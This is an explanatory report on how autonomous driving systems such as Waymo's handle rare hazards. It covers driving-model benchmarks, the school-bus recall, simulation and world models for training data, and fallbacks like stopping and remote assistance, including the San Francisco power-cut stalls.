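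Written reasoning can also make driving worse. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo with and without written reasoning on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. The reasoning improved driving on 14.5% of routes, worsened it on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest. They then trained a very small network to decide, frame by frame, whether SimLingo should write anything. This raised SimLingo's success rate from 67.3% to 76.2% and cut its average delay from 1.40 seconds, in which a car at 40 mph travels 25 metres, to 0.55 seconds.

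The same change helped much less in unfamiliar situations. BLUE succeeded on 59.0% of the changed Fail2Drive routes, compared with SimLingo's 55.0%, and its success rate fell by 29.8% from the standard routes, nearly as much as SimLingo's. The best learned model in Ling and colleagues' comparison, BridgeDrive, succeeded on 75.0% of the changed routes and 95.0% of the standard ones, a fall of 21.1%, which is close to the average for the original seven models. Newer models drive better overall, but most still lose about as large a share of their success as older models when the scene changes.

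### Endless situations, few responses

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) offers a reply to Marcus. It accepts that unusual situations are open-ended, but argues that they demand a much smaller set of behaviours. A developer can't prepare a car separately for a crocodile, a mattress and a parade, but all three call for braking. The developer can train braking directly and rely on the model's general knowledge to recognise when the path is blocked.

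To test this, Theodoridis and colleagues edited real recordings from NAVSIM and from a public Nvidia collection. They inserted a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian or a stationary car at a point that the recorded car would reach 0.5 to 2 seconds later. The object appears in the right position in every camera view and earlier frame that a model receives, and nothing else in the images changes apart from its shadow. The researchers then compared the paths that a model planned with and without the object:

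ΔP = P(path planned with the object visible) − P(path planned without it)

P is the percentage of paths that avoid collisions that would be the car's fault and, where map data allows the check, stay on the road. Both kinds of path are scored in the scene with the object, so ΔP is zero if a model ignores the object completely.

Six recent models reacted weakly to pedestrians inserted into the scene. When the pedestrian was crossing, 35% of AutoVLA's paths changed by less than 5 centimetres on average. Alpamayo 1.5 had the best single result, in a test with a pedestrian standing two seconds away, but 62% of its paths were still unsafe. Its explanations usually mentioned the pedestrian and the need to slow or stop, much as Cercola and colleagues had found.

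Ordinary training seemed to weaken the reactions. ReCogDrive, another of the six, was trained in three stages, and its NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 90.8. Over the same stages, its ΔP for a stationary car at low speeds fell from 10.4 to 3.3 points. Emergencies are rare in NAVSIM, so a model can raise its score while getting worse at handling them.

Theodoridis and colleagues then taught ReCogDrive to brake. Trial and error would have been a poor method, because it can only strengthen good responses that the model already tries. In 300 dangerous scenes with 32 attempts at each, it would have reinforced a safe path in only 1.3% of them. The researchers instead wrote the right answer themselves. They kept the path that the human had driven and changed the speed, using a steady deceleration of

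a = v² / (2s), up to a maximum of 8 m/s²

where v is the car's speed and s is the distance to a point 1 metre before the object. A car at 10 m/s with a pedestrian 15 metres ahead has 14 metres in which to stop, so it should brake at 3.6 m/s². If the pedestrian is only 5 metres ahead, the formula gives 12.5, which is more than the brakes can deliver. At the maximum of 8, the car would still hit the pedestrian, but at about 16 km/h instead of 36.

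A model trained only on such scenes might learn to brake whenever an image looked edited. A third of the training examples therefore had the same objects beside the car's path, where the car should keep driving, and another third were unedited recordings. The training took just 276 steps and changed only the part of ReCogDrive that produces the path.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in safe paths, same types of object | +0.5 points | +41.4 points |
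| Gain in safe paths, animals (not in the new training) | +0.1 points | +28.1 points |
| Safe paths in unedited images | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| NAVSIM score for ordinary driving | 86.2 | 86.0 |

The results for animals test the reply to Marcus most directly. The added training contained no animals, yet the model braked for them much more often afterwards, which suggests that it had learned something about blocked paths in general. However, the gain was about a third smaller than for the familiar types of object.

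With the unedited images, the model could not have been reacting only to signs of editing. They show a real vehicle, almost stationary, 5 to 15 metres ahead. The researchers changed only the speed they reported to the model, so the car seemed to be approaching it too fast. Even after training, nearly half of the paths in this test were unsafe, although in some cases the car may have been too close to stop.

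The results have other limits. The researchers retrained only one model and tested it on single plans instead of continuous driving. They used mainly three kinds of object and one kind of emergency, a nearby obstacle in the car's path. Wet concrete and floodwater don't block the path in this way, so a car that is very good at braking for obstacles may still mistake wet concrete for ordinary road and drive onto it.

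*Fail2Drive* also shows that a model can fail to use a behaviour it already has. Its strongest models could stop for pedestrians and stop signs, but they didn't stop at a blocked road. Theodoridis and colleagues have a good answer to the claim that a developer must train for every object separately, but they have not shown that a model will choose the right behaviour when the danger is of a different kind or when two sensible behaviours conflict.

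### Stopping for a school bus and then driving on

Waymo's cars have faced a conflict of this second kind on public roads. In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the signals end. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove past them too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to features in Waymo's software that keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could conclude that the car was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on. The features are older than the problem, which appeared after an update, widely installed in mid-September, that changed how the software predicts what other road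 users intend to do.

The cars had recognised the bus, and their behaviour already included stopping for it, so more pictures of buses or more braking practice would not have fixed this fault. The software applied a second rule, sensible in itself, at the wrong moment. In the flood recall, the car also detected the hazard and slowed, but it did not stop. Testing for such conflicts is difficult because the number of combinations of rules grows much faster than the number of rules. This gives Marcus's argument some force even if the list of behaviours is short.

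Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the fault. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, it installed new software on all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over getting out of the way. On 2 December, its Safety Board decided on the recall.

By January 2026, Waymo had received at least two dozen violations in Austin for improperly passing school buses, at least four of them after the software update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that its cars performed better around school buses than human drivers did.

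At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus during that stop.

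In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents in the agency's earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

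That majority doesn't prove that the update failed. The fault had existed on the road for only about two months before the update, so the later period may have been longer. NHTSA also has not published the total or the rate per encounter. In its query, NHTSA will examine what caused the later incidents. If the software was again moving cars that should have stayed still, Waymo fixed one version of the conflict and missed others.

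## Collecting and simulating rare events for training

Many improvements to self-driving cars begin with a few cars handling something badly. Engineers turn the events into training data or new rules, and every car receives the result. Waymo's school-bus update, for example, went to every affected car, although only some of them had driven past a bus.

### How a fleet learns from a surprise

Waymo describes this as a repeating cycle. With the search and labelling steps filled in from published research, it works like this:

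1. Flag the event. A model that Waymo calls the Critic goes through the driving logs and picks out poor driving.
2. Search the logs for similar events, since one example is rarely enough.
3. Label them, which includes working out what the car should have done.
4. Retrain the network on these examples together with ordinary driving.
5. Test the new version in simulation, where the Critic checks that the fault has gone.
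6. Release the software to the fleet if a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

A search for rare events has to discard almost all of the recorded driving. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched 6,391,012 miles of recent driving. Software that combined fixed rules with a vision-language model looked for events in categories such as construction, debris and special vehicles, and kept 6,888 miles. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total. For some of the events, experts also scored three possible paths from 0 to 10, because there is often more than one good response and the recorded one may not be the best.

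Another way to search is to score each image by how rare its contents are. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses this formula for each element in its driving scenes:

r = log((N + α) / (n + α))

N is the number of images, n is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that avoids division by zero. Suppose α is 1 and a collection has a million images. Cones that appear in 20,000 of them score 3.9, and a concrete mixer that appears in 50 scores 9.9. The image's total includes a correction so that a crowded street doesn't score highly just for containing many common things. But the software can only count elements it has labelled, so a wet slab that it has labelled as road adds nothing to the score.

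An engineer can get round this by searching with a picture. For example, a photograph of one wet slab could help to find others. *SearchAD* (2026) provides a test for software that finds rare driving images from a text description or an example image.

Some filters would miss useful failures in which the car should have reacted to something unusual but didn't. *nuReasoning* (2026) uses Google's Gemini to rate 30-second clips, and counts a clip as valuable only if something unusual clearly changed the car's behaviour. This rule removes clips of unusual things that didn't affect the driving, such as a strange vehicle parked well out of the way. It would probably also remove a clip of a car driving past a ramp closure sign without reacting.

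The Critic could have a similar blind spot. Waymo says that without a good Critic, its driving software risks "grading its own homework", but the company develops the driving software, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. If that model treated wet concrete as ordinary road, the car might drive onto it, the simulator might let the car cross, and the Critic might find nothing wrong. Complaints from passengers, police and city officials are a valuable check because they don't depend on the model.

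### Learning between releases

A self-driving car doesn't learn during a drive, because its model's weights stay fixed until the fleet gets a new software version. If it nearly drives into wet concrete at nine in the morning, it will probably make the same mistake in the same situation at ten, even if its recording is already being prepared for training.

During the drive, the car keeps updating its estimates of where it is and what surrounds it, and the company can send out a corrected map within minutes. But a map correction only helps cars at that location, while retraining can help them on streets where nobody has reported a problem.

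A network could also adjust its own weights while the car drives, as in the Boston and Singapore experiments on adaptation during a test. A robotaxi company has good reason to avoid this, because after the first adjustment a car would no longer be running the software that passed the safety review, and each car's network might change in a different way.

Because the model weights in each car are fixed, improvements have to wait for a software update. According to the freeway recall report filed with NHTSA, Waymo took six weeks after the Bay Area incidents of May 2026 to update the software in every driverless car, and it relied on freeway restrictions for most of that time.

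### From replay to generated streets

Engineers use simulation both to train the software and to check it before release. The simplest kind is replay, which feeds a recorded drive to a new version of the software. Replay works well for checking whether the perception system now detects a cone that it missed before. It is much less useful once the new version chooses a different action, because the recorded traffic doesn't react and the camera images still show the street from where the old version drove.

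Closed-loop simulation therefore needs images from positions that no camera occupied. One way to get them is to reconstruct a real street in three dimensions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLongTail*, explain how Nvidia's simulator AlpaSim does this:

1. It places the camera recordings, the car's path, the other road users and the map in one coordinate system.
2. It builds a three-dimensional model of the street, typically from a very large number of small, blurry patches of colour. This technique is known as Gaussian splatting.
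3. It adds a solid ground surface, lanes and road edges, so that it can detect collisions and cars leaving the road.
4. It renders what each camera would capture from the car's current position.
5. The driving software chooses an action, the simulator moves the car, and the last two steps repeat.

A simulation built from camera recordings is realistic near the recorded route but not further away, where the cameras recorded little or nothing. A world model can generate the missing parts, or a whole street that doesn't exist, but there is no guarantee that what it generates is right.

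### The Waymo World Model

In February 2026 Waymo introduced a world model that generates camera and lidar data together. Waymo adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned from a very large and varied set of videos and generates scenes that respond to a user's actions. Waymo trained the model further to produce lidar data like that from its own sensors. According to Waymo, most of the industry's simulation models learn only from driving data, so they have little basis for simulating things that no car in the fleet has met.

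Waymo hasn't explained in detail how the model keeps the two kinds of data consistent. Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *M4World*, describe one method, which they developed at the Chinese delivery company Meituan and two research institutes. They turn each lidar scan into an image with 128 rows, one for each beam, and 1,300 columns. The value of each pixel is the distance d to the nearest surface, rescaled from a range of 0 to 100 metres:

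x = d / 50 − 1

A distance of 20 metres to a surface becomes −0.6. With distances in this form, the same network can generate the lidar scan and the camera images side by side, exchanging information between them at every fifth layer. A lorry in the camera image should then also appear in the scan, at the right distance.

Small flaws matter more in a generated lidar scan than in a generated image. A standard technique for making generated images follow instructions also tends to make their colours too strong. In a lidar scan, the same effect moves surfaces closer or further away, so Cheng and colleagues used a different technique for the scans.

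Waymo's demonstrations of simulated scenes include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, a large fire, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Others show a lorry facing the wrong way across the road, an elephant, a lion, and a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur. Engineers can change a scene with a text prompt, rearrange its roads and traffic, or make the car take a different path. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded there.

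The demonstrations show what scenes the model can generate, but not whether training on them makes cars drive better. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. About two months later, a Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater and still drove into it. Waymo hasn't said whether its cars had trained on simulated floods, so the accident doesn't prove that such training fails. But it does mean that being able to simulate a hazard is weak evidence that a company's cars can handle it.

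World models can also mislead engineers who are investigating a past event. Suppose a Waymo car waited for a cyclist, and engineers want to know whether it could safely have gone first. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that current models receive only the recording up to the moment of decision, and not what happened afterwards, which might show that the cyclist was about to turn. The models therefore generate a plausible future for a cyclist in general, which is fine for training but may be wrong for that particular cyclist.

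### A truck full of trees

The clearest measured benefit is in detecting trucks that carry large trees. From behind, the branches hide almost the whole vehicle, so a detector trained on ordinary trucks may not recognise it. Cheng and colleagues found fewer than five clips of such trucks in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving.

They used these clips to adapt M4World. Half of the examples in this extra training showed the rare truck and half showed ordinary driving, so that the model would keep its general abilities. They also left the original weights unchanged and trained only a small set of added ones for a few hundred steps. The adapted model then generated 500 ten-second clips of tree trucks in different settings.

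A detector trained on 50,000 real clips found 1.0% of the tree trucks in the test. Adding 500 synthetic clips, about 1% of the training data, raised this to 69.7%. The detector's average precision on ordinary objects barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%.

The test had only 99 labelled boxes, and the detector went from finding one of them to finding 69. Such trucks were scarce in the logs, so many of the boxes may show the same few vehicles, perhaps even those used to adapt the generator. Cheng and colleagues also didn't report how well the detector does when it trains repeatedly on the few real clips, which would show how much of the gain came from the variety of the generated data. A car must also respond correctly to the truck once it finds it, but they have yet to test driving in a closed loop.

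### Turning dashcam videos into training data

OpenLongTail starts from real recordings of rare events. Drivers' dashcams capture plenty of these, but a dashcam faces forwards, while a driving model such as Nvidia's Alpamayo R1 also needs views to the sides. Liu and colleagues fill in the missing views:

1. Software estimates the car's path and the distance to everything in the front video.
2. It shifts the pixels to where they would appear from each side camera. For the rear cameras it uses earlier frames, because what was ahead a moment ago is now behind.
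3. A video model generates whatever is still missing, and uses the finished views to keep the next ones consistent.

They then trained Alpamayo R1 on different mixtures of data and tested it on rare events in AlpaSim. A higher score is better.

| Data added to Alpamayo R1's training | Score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 randomly chosen drives | 0.716 | 11.1% |
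| The same drives and Nvidia's rare events, with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| The same drives and Nvidia's rare events, with recorded side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| The same drives, with Nvidia's and Waymo's rare events and generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Randomly chosen drives alone account for 85% of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748 that Liu and colleagues emphasise. The fair baseline for the rare events is the score with only those drives, 0.716, so the rare events added 0.032 points. That gain came entirely from complicated junctions, where the score rose from 0.659 to 0.747. The score fell slightly for cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks.

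The collision rates are also less precise than they look. The study describes 53 test events with two runs each, but the percentages match fractions with denominators of 17 or 18, such as 2/18 for 11.1%. The improvement from 11.1% to zero may therefore reflect a difference of only two collisions.

Generated side views did nearly as well as recorded ones, which is the more convincing result. If that holds up in larger tests, companies could learn from rare events that other people have filmed. However, the scores cover only rare events, so they don't measure how the added clips affected ordinary driving.

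Training on more rare events didn't always help. Adding Waymo's videos improved the results for cyclists, unusual vehicles and roadworks, but the score at complicated junctions fell from 0.747 to 0.699. Nvidia's collection had 62 cases in which police officers or workers directed traffic, while Waymo's had none. The added clips may have shifted the training towards ordinary junctions, where cars can rely on the lane markings.

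### Convincing pictures with the wrong physics

A generated video can look right while the car in it moves in a way that no real car could. Tyres can only provide a limited force, so a car's acceleration has to satisfy

√(aₓ² + a_y²) ≤ μg

Here aₓ is the acceleration forwards or backwards, a_y is the acceleration sideways, μ is the friction between tyre and road, and g is 9.8 m/s². A car at 40 mph can stop in about 20 metres on a dry road where μ is 0.8, but it needs about 82 metres on ice where μ is 0.2. A video in which the car stops on ice in 40 metres may look convincing, and software trained on it could learn to brake too late.

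*VehDyn* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 video world models for errors of this kind. The researchers made videos of 10,080 combinations of vehicle, speed, manoeuvre, friction, place and lighting, and used an established vehicle simulator to calculate the correct motion. Eleven of the models were trained on these videos before the test. The researchers then measured how the car moved in each video the models generated.

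Ten of the 12 models came within 20% of the reference videos' score for the car's path. On dynamics, which covers the grip limit and the response to changes in conditions such as speed and friction, the best model reached 91.6% of the reference score and the next best 82.9%. The best model on dynamics ranked ninth for visual quality, and the best-looking one ranked eighth on dynamics, so engineers can't choose a simulator by how good its videos look.

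Other tests have also found physical errors in generated scenes. In *WorldLens* (2025), six earlier driving models averaged between 2.3 and 2.6 out of 10 for physical plausibility. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) cites findings that generated collisions often violate the conservation of momentum. None of these results covers Waymo's model. Waymo says its simulator combines generated sensor data with an explicit record of the objects and roads in the scene, which could prevent some of these errors.

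A simulator can also calculate the motion and leave only the images to a visual model. *TerrainForge* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this with reconstructed Waymo recordings. It changes the height, slope or friction of the road, then uses a model of a four-wheeled vehicle to calculate how each car would move with the same controls. On hills and dips, the calculated speeds stayed within 0.01 m/s of those from an established simulator. The calculation has to include the surrounding cars, because when they kept their recorded motion on a new hill crest, the largest error in the gap to the car ahead was typically 1.5 metres.

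Even with better physics, developers must choose what to simulate. Waymo's model generated an elephant only after someone requested one. A simulator that randomly combines rain, roadworks and a turning bus in thousands of ways may produce a failure that nobody expected, but it mostly rearranges things its developers have already included. Waymo says that finding every edge case is impossible and that no amount of simulation replaces driverless miles. It remains unclear how many kinds of rare event are left to find.

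### What a useful simulation of wet concrete would need

In August 2023, a robotaxi drove into wet concrete. A developer could now use a world model to generate that scene, and it would probably look convincing, but training on it might improve the car's driving very little.

The main difficulty is simulating the sensor data. M4World's lidar images record distances but not the strength of each echo, so a wet slab and a dry one at the same height could look identical. A useful generator would have to reproduce the weak and missing echoes from a wet surface, and how they return as the slab dries. It would need real examples to learn from. A company could make these by pouring slabs on a private site and recording them as they set, from different distances, in sun, in rain and at night. The tree trucks suggest that a few recordings may help a lot, though a truck covered in branches is far more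 distinctive than a flat grey slab.

The training scenes would also need formwork, cones, workers and mixer lorries. Cheng and colleagues have already replaced a bus with a cement mixer in a video by editing the first frame and using M4World to generate the rest. The scenes should vary enough that the car doesn't depend on one clue. They should also include harmless lookalikes, such as wet tarmac or a hardened slab with a cone left beside it, because the car might otherwise learn to stop for every grey patch.

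Sinking wheels need a different model of the road. In TerrainForge, the road has a height, a slope and a friction value at every point, but it doesn't give way under a tyre. Lowering the friction wouldn't help, because the car would slide across the slab instead of getting stuck in it. In the simplest model of a soft surface, the wheel sinks until the ground pushes back as hard as the wheel presses down:

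s = F / k

In the equation F = ks, F is the load on the wheel, k is the stiffness of the ground and s is how far the wheel sinks. A car of 2,200 kilograms puts about 5,400 newtons on each wheel. If the slab resisted with 600 newtons for every centimetre of depth, the wheels would sink 9 centimetres. Real wet concrete also flows, sticks to the tyres and stiffens by the hour, so k would have to come from measurements. A world model is unlikely to reproduce this behaviour by itself. *WorldPhy* (2026), a robotics benchmark, found persistent weaknesses in how 13 such models handled contact and support between objects.

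A company that only wants its cars to stay out of wet concrete can skip most of the work of simulating how a car sinks. The simulator can end the run with a penalty as soon as a tyre touches the slab, as it would if the car left the road. Sinking matters when a car is already in the concrete and has to stop or reverse, or when the slab may be hard enough to cross. The company should therefore work on the sensor data first. It would then have to test the retrained car at the edge of a real slab that was not in the training data, because a test in generated scenes would repeat any mistakes the generator makes.

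## Stopping, restricting service and asking a person for help

A car may reach wet concrete before its company has trained it to recognise it. If the software registers uncertainty, the car can stop or ask a person for help. The company can also keep its cars away from places and conditions that they handle badly. These fallbacks make the service safer, but they can also make the cars seem better at recognising road conditions and objects than they are.

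### Stopping

California requires a driverless car to be able to enter a low-risk state, called a minimal risk condition, automatically when its driving system fails. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says that the car typically does this by stopping, ideally out of traffic but sometimes in a traffic lane.

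The car chooses where and how to stop, and it may do so when the staff who are meant to help it do not respond. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told US Senator Edward Markey that a lorry would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if its request for help went unanswered. Waymo told Markey in a letter that a car that loses contact with the company's staff can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over.

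A car that stops in a junction can hold up an ambulance, and one that stops in a fast lane can cause a collision, though stopping at an empty kerb does little harm. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. Under the levels of automation set by the engineering society SAE, a level 4 car must reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car may need a person to take over. Smith thinks a car that simply pauses in a live lane to wait for advice, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3.

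Stopped cars can also trap each other. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) reports that about a dozen Waymos got stuck in San Francisco gridlock on 4 July 2026, some until their batteries ran out, and that roadside crews and tow trucks had to clear them.

### Restricting where and when the cars drive

A company can also narrow the operational design domain, as Waymo did with its flood limits and its freeway pause. People, not the car, make this decision, usually in response to a forecast, a series of incidents or a regulator's order. The car still does all the driving within the new limits.

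Restricting service works best before the cars reach the hazard. In the San Francisco storm of 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its service only after cars had got stuck (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). A late pause stops new rides, but cars already on the road still have to park or return to a depot through the same conditions.

Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if they risk being overloaded, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more staff or transfers work to another centre.

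### Asking a person

Waymo's remote assistance works like this, according to its letter and to the description of its system that Tangermann (2026), in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, relayed:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request, sometimes even when it could confidently carry on.
2. The request goes to a free agent who has the training for that type of question.
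3. The agent looks at live video from the exterior cameras, then answers the question, picks a lane or proposes a path.
4. The car checks the advice against what its sensors detect and follows or rejects it.
5. The agent goes back to the pool and waits for a request from another car.

The agents don't watch the cars between requests, so they can't help a car that doesn't ask.

Other companies give their staff more information. A car from Motional, another robotaxi developer, sends a proposed plan with its request for help. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. Zoox's staff can see what the car has detected and what it plans to do.

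All these companies stress that the car can reject bad advice. This protects well against a suggested path that would hit a cyclist, because the car can detect the cyclist. It protects much less against a wrong answer to a question, because the car asks when its own evidence is unclear, and it is then least able to tell that the answer is wrong. The Waymo in Austin that asked whether a school bus had active signals accepted the wrong answer and drove past the bus.

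### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a person at a distance steers, accelerates and brakes. Delay matters much more than it does when the person only gives advice, because a remote driver is reacting to old pictures. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies and follow-up questions, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 25 mph travels 3.4 metres in that time. Nobody has established a comparable limit for advice.

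| Company | Can staff drive the car? | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | No, apart from an unused 2 mph tool | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed |
| Zoox | No | 333 ms at worst |
| Motional | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | No | 200 ms |
| May Mobility | No | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
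| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |

Waymo built its tool for a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forwards at fixed steering angles until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

Tesla's staff have more power. The company told Markey in March 2026 that they can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards and reboot its systems. As a last resort, they can take direct control of a stationary car to move it out of a bad position. Seven weeks earlier, Tesla's vice-president Lars Moravy had testified that the controls for going, stopping and steering "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". Moravy was talking about security and may only have meant hackers, but anyone relying on his testimony would have misunderstood what Tesla's own staff can do.

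### How often the cars ask

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff help the cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said that people can learn little from the raw number of requests, because the car resolves the "vast majority" of them before an agent answers. It said that agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 cars that drive more than four million miles a week. That is one agent for every 43 cars, so the agents can't be driving them all, but this ratio doesn't show that the cars rarely need help. Four million miles a week is about 340 miles for each hour that an agent is on duty. If agents spent half their time on requests, at 30 seconds each, they could answer one for about every six miles driven. The true rate may be far lower, and Waymo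 says that requests per mile have fallen, but the staffing figures aren't enough to calculate it.

Motional gave the only figures on what its cars need remote help with. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The company credits better lane changes and avoidance, which is plausible. But the share could also have fallen because remote interactions about other things became more common, and Motional didn't publish the total number of interactions.

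### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop. But the software sometimes sent a person a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for an answer.

The times below come from Waymo's (2026) account to the state's utilities commission and from the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

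| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail, and Waymo's cars cope |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo to let other units in |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo delays it by 40 minutes |
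| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo blocks one of their units |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the most reports of stalled cars |

Waymo announced the suspension a little after 7 p.m., according to Mission Local (2025). The company directed its cars to pull over and park, returned them to depots in waves and resumed service the next day.

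Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. In the other cases, at least 63, people had to retrieve the car, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. SFCTA seems to have confused stops with cars when it said that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

Not all of these stops were at dark signals, since some cars were caught in traffic. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, at least three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no such stop. But Waymo hasn't said how many of the crossings a person confirmed, so the figure doesn't show how often the cars managed without help.

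SFMTA, the city's transport agency, identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymos blocked public transport in seven of the 42. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA thinks its counts are too low because staff were busy with the emergency.

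The delays grew so long because a backlog keeps growing for as long as requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If a requests arrive each minute, staff can answer s of them, and the surge has lasted t minutes, a new request will wait about

W = (a − s) × t / s

Suppose staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 24 arrive. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting and the next one will wait six minutes, though demand is only 20% above capacity. Seventy agents can serve 3,000 cars only because few cars normally request help at the same moment. During the power cut, hundreds of cars sent the same question at once.

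Smith suggested that poor management of the queue might have made this worse. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff freed them mattered, and a system that treats each car separately could easily get that order wrong.

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who analysed Waymo's utility pole crash, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", not a failure of the cars' software. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He is right about the suspension, since nearly an hour passed between the surge and the pause. But the software was also at fault. Waymo had designed its cars to wait for an answer, and some waited in junctions. The company says its cars can pull over when the connection fails, but here they stood in traffic because answers came very slowly.

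Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). More staff would help, but a company would need a great many to respond when most of its cars request help at once, so it is cheaper to have cars that need help less often.

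### When the car should go without an answer

Waymo chose that second remedy. It had set up the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when the fleet was small. It now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and staff can mark a region as having a power cut. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

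According to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles*, Waymo attorney Allison Drutchas told a federal safety forum that the car should "sort of trust its opinion and proceed", even without a response, when extra caution is no longer appropriate.

A simple comparison shows why this can be right. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

W < p × C

where W is the expected wait in minutes, p is the chance that the car is wrong and a person would correct it, and C is the harm of that mistake, measured in minutes of blocking a junction. Suppose p is 1 in 1,000 and the mistake is as bad as blocking the junction for 1,000 minutes. The car should then wait up to a minute. That is plenty when answers take ten seconds, but not when they take six minutes. If the car also knows that the whole district has lost power, a dark signal is almost certainly off, and p might fall to 1 in 10,000. It should then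 wait no more than six seconds.

The same reasoning doesn't support driving across a smooth grey patch that might be wet concrete, because the chance of a mistake may be high and the car can usually turn round or pull over instead. For dark signals, by contrast, Waymo's cars already had a suitable rule and needed only enough confidence to apply it. Part of that confidence now comes from a marker that staff put on a region, which is knowledge stored in the operating rules rather than an improvement in perception.

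### Telling the car's ability from the help it gets

A passenger can't tell whether a car crossed a dark junction alone or after an agent clicked "yes". A car also looks just as competent if it never meets a flood because its company paused the service. People in the street help too. Waymo pays tow-truck drivers more than $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*.

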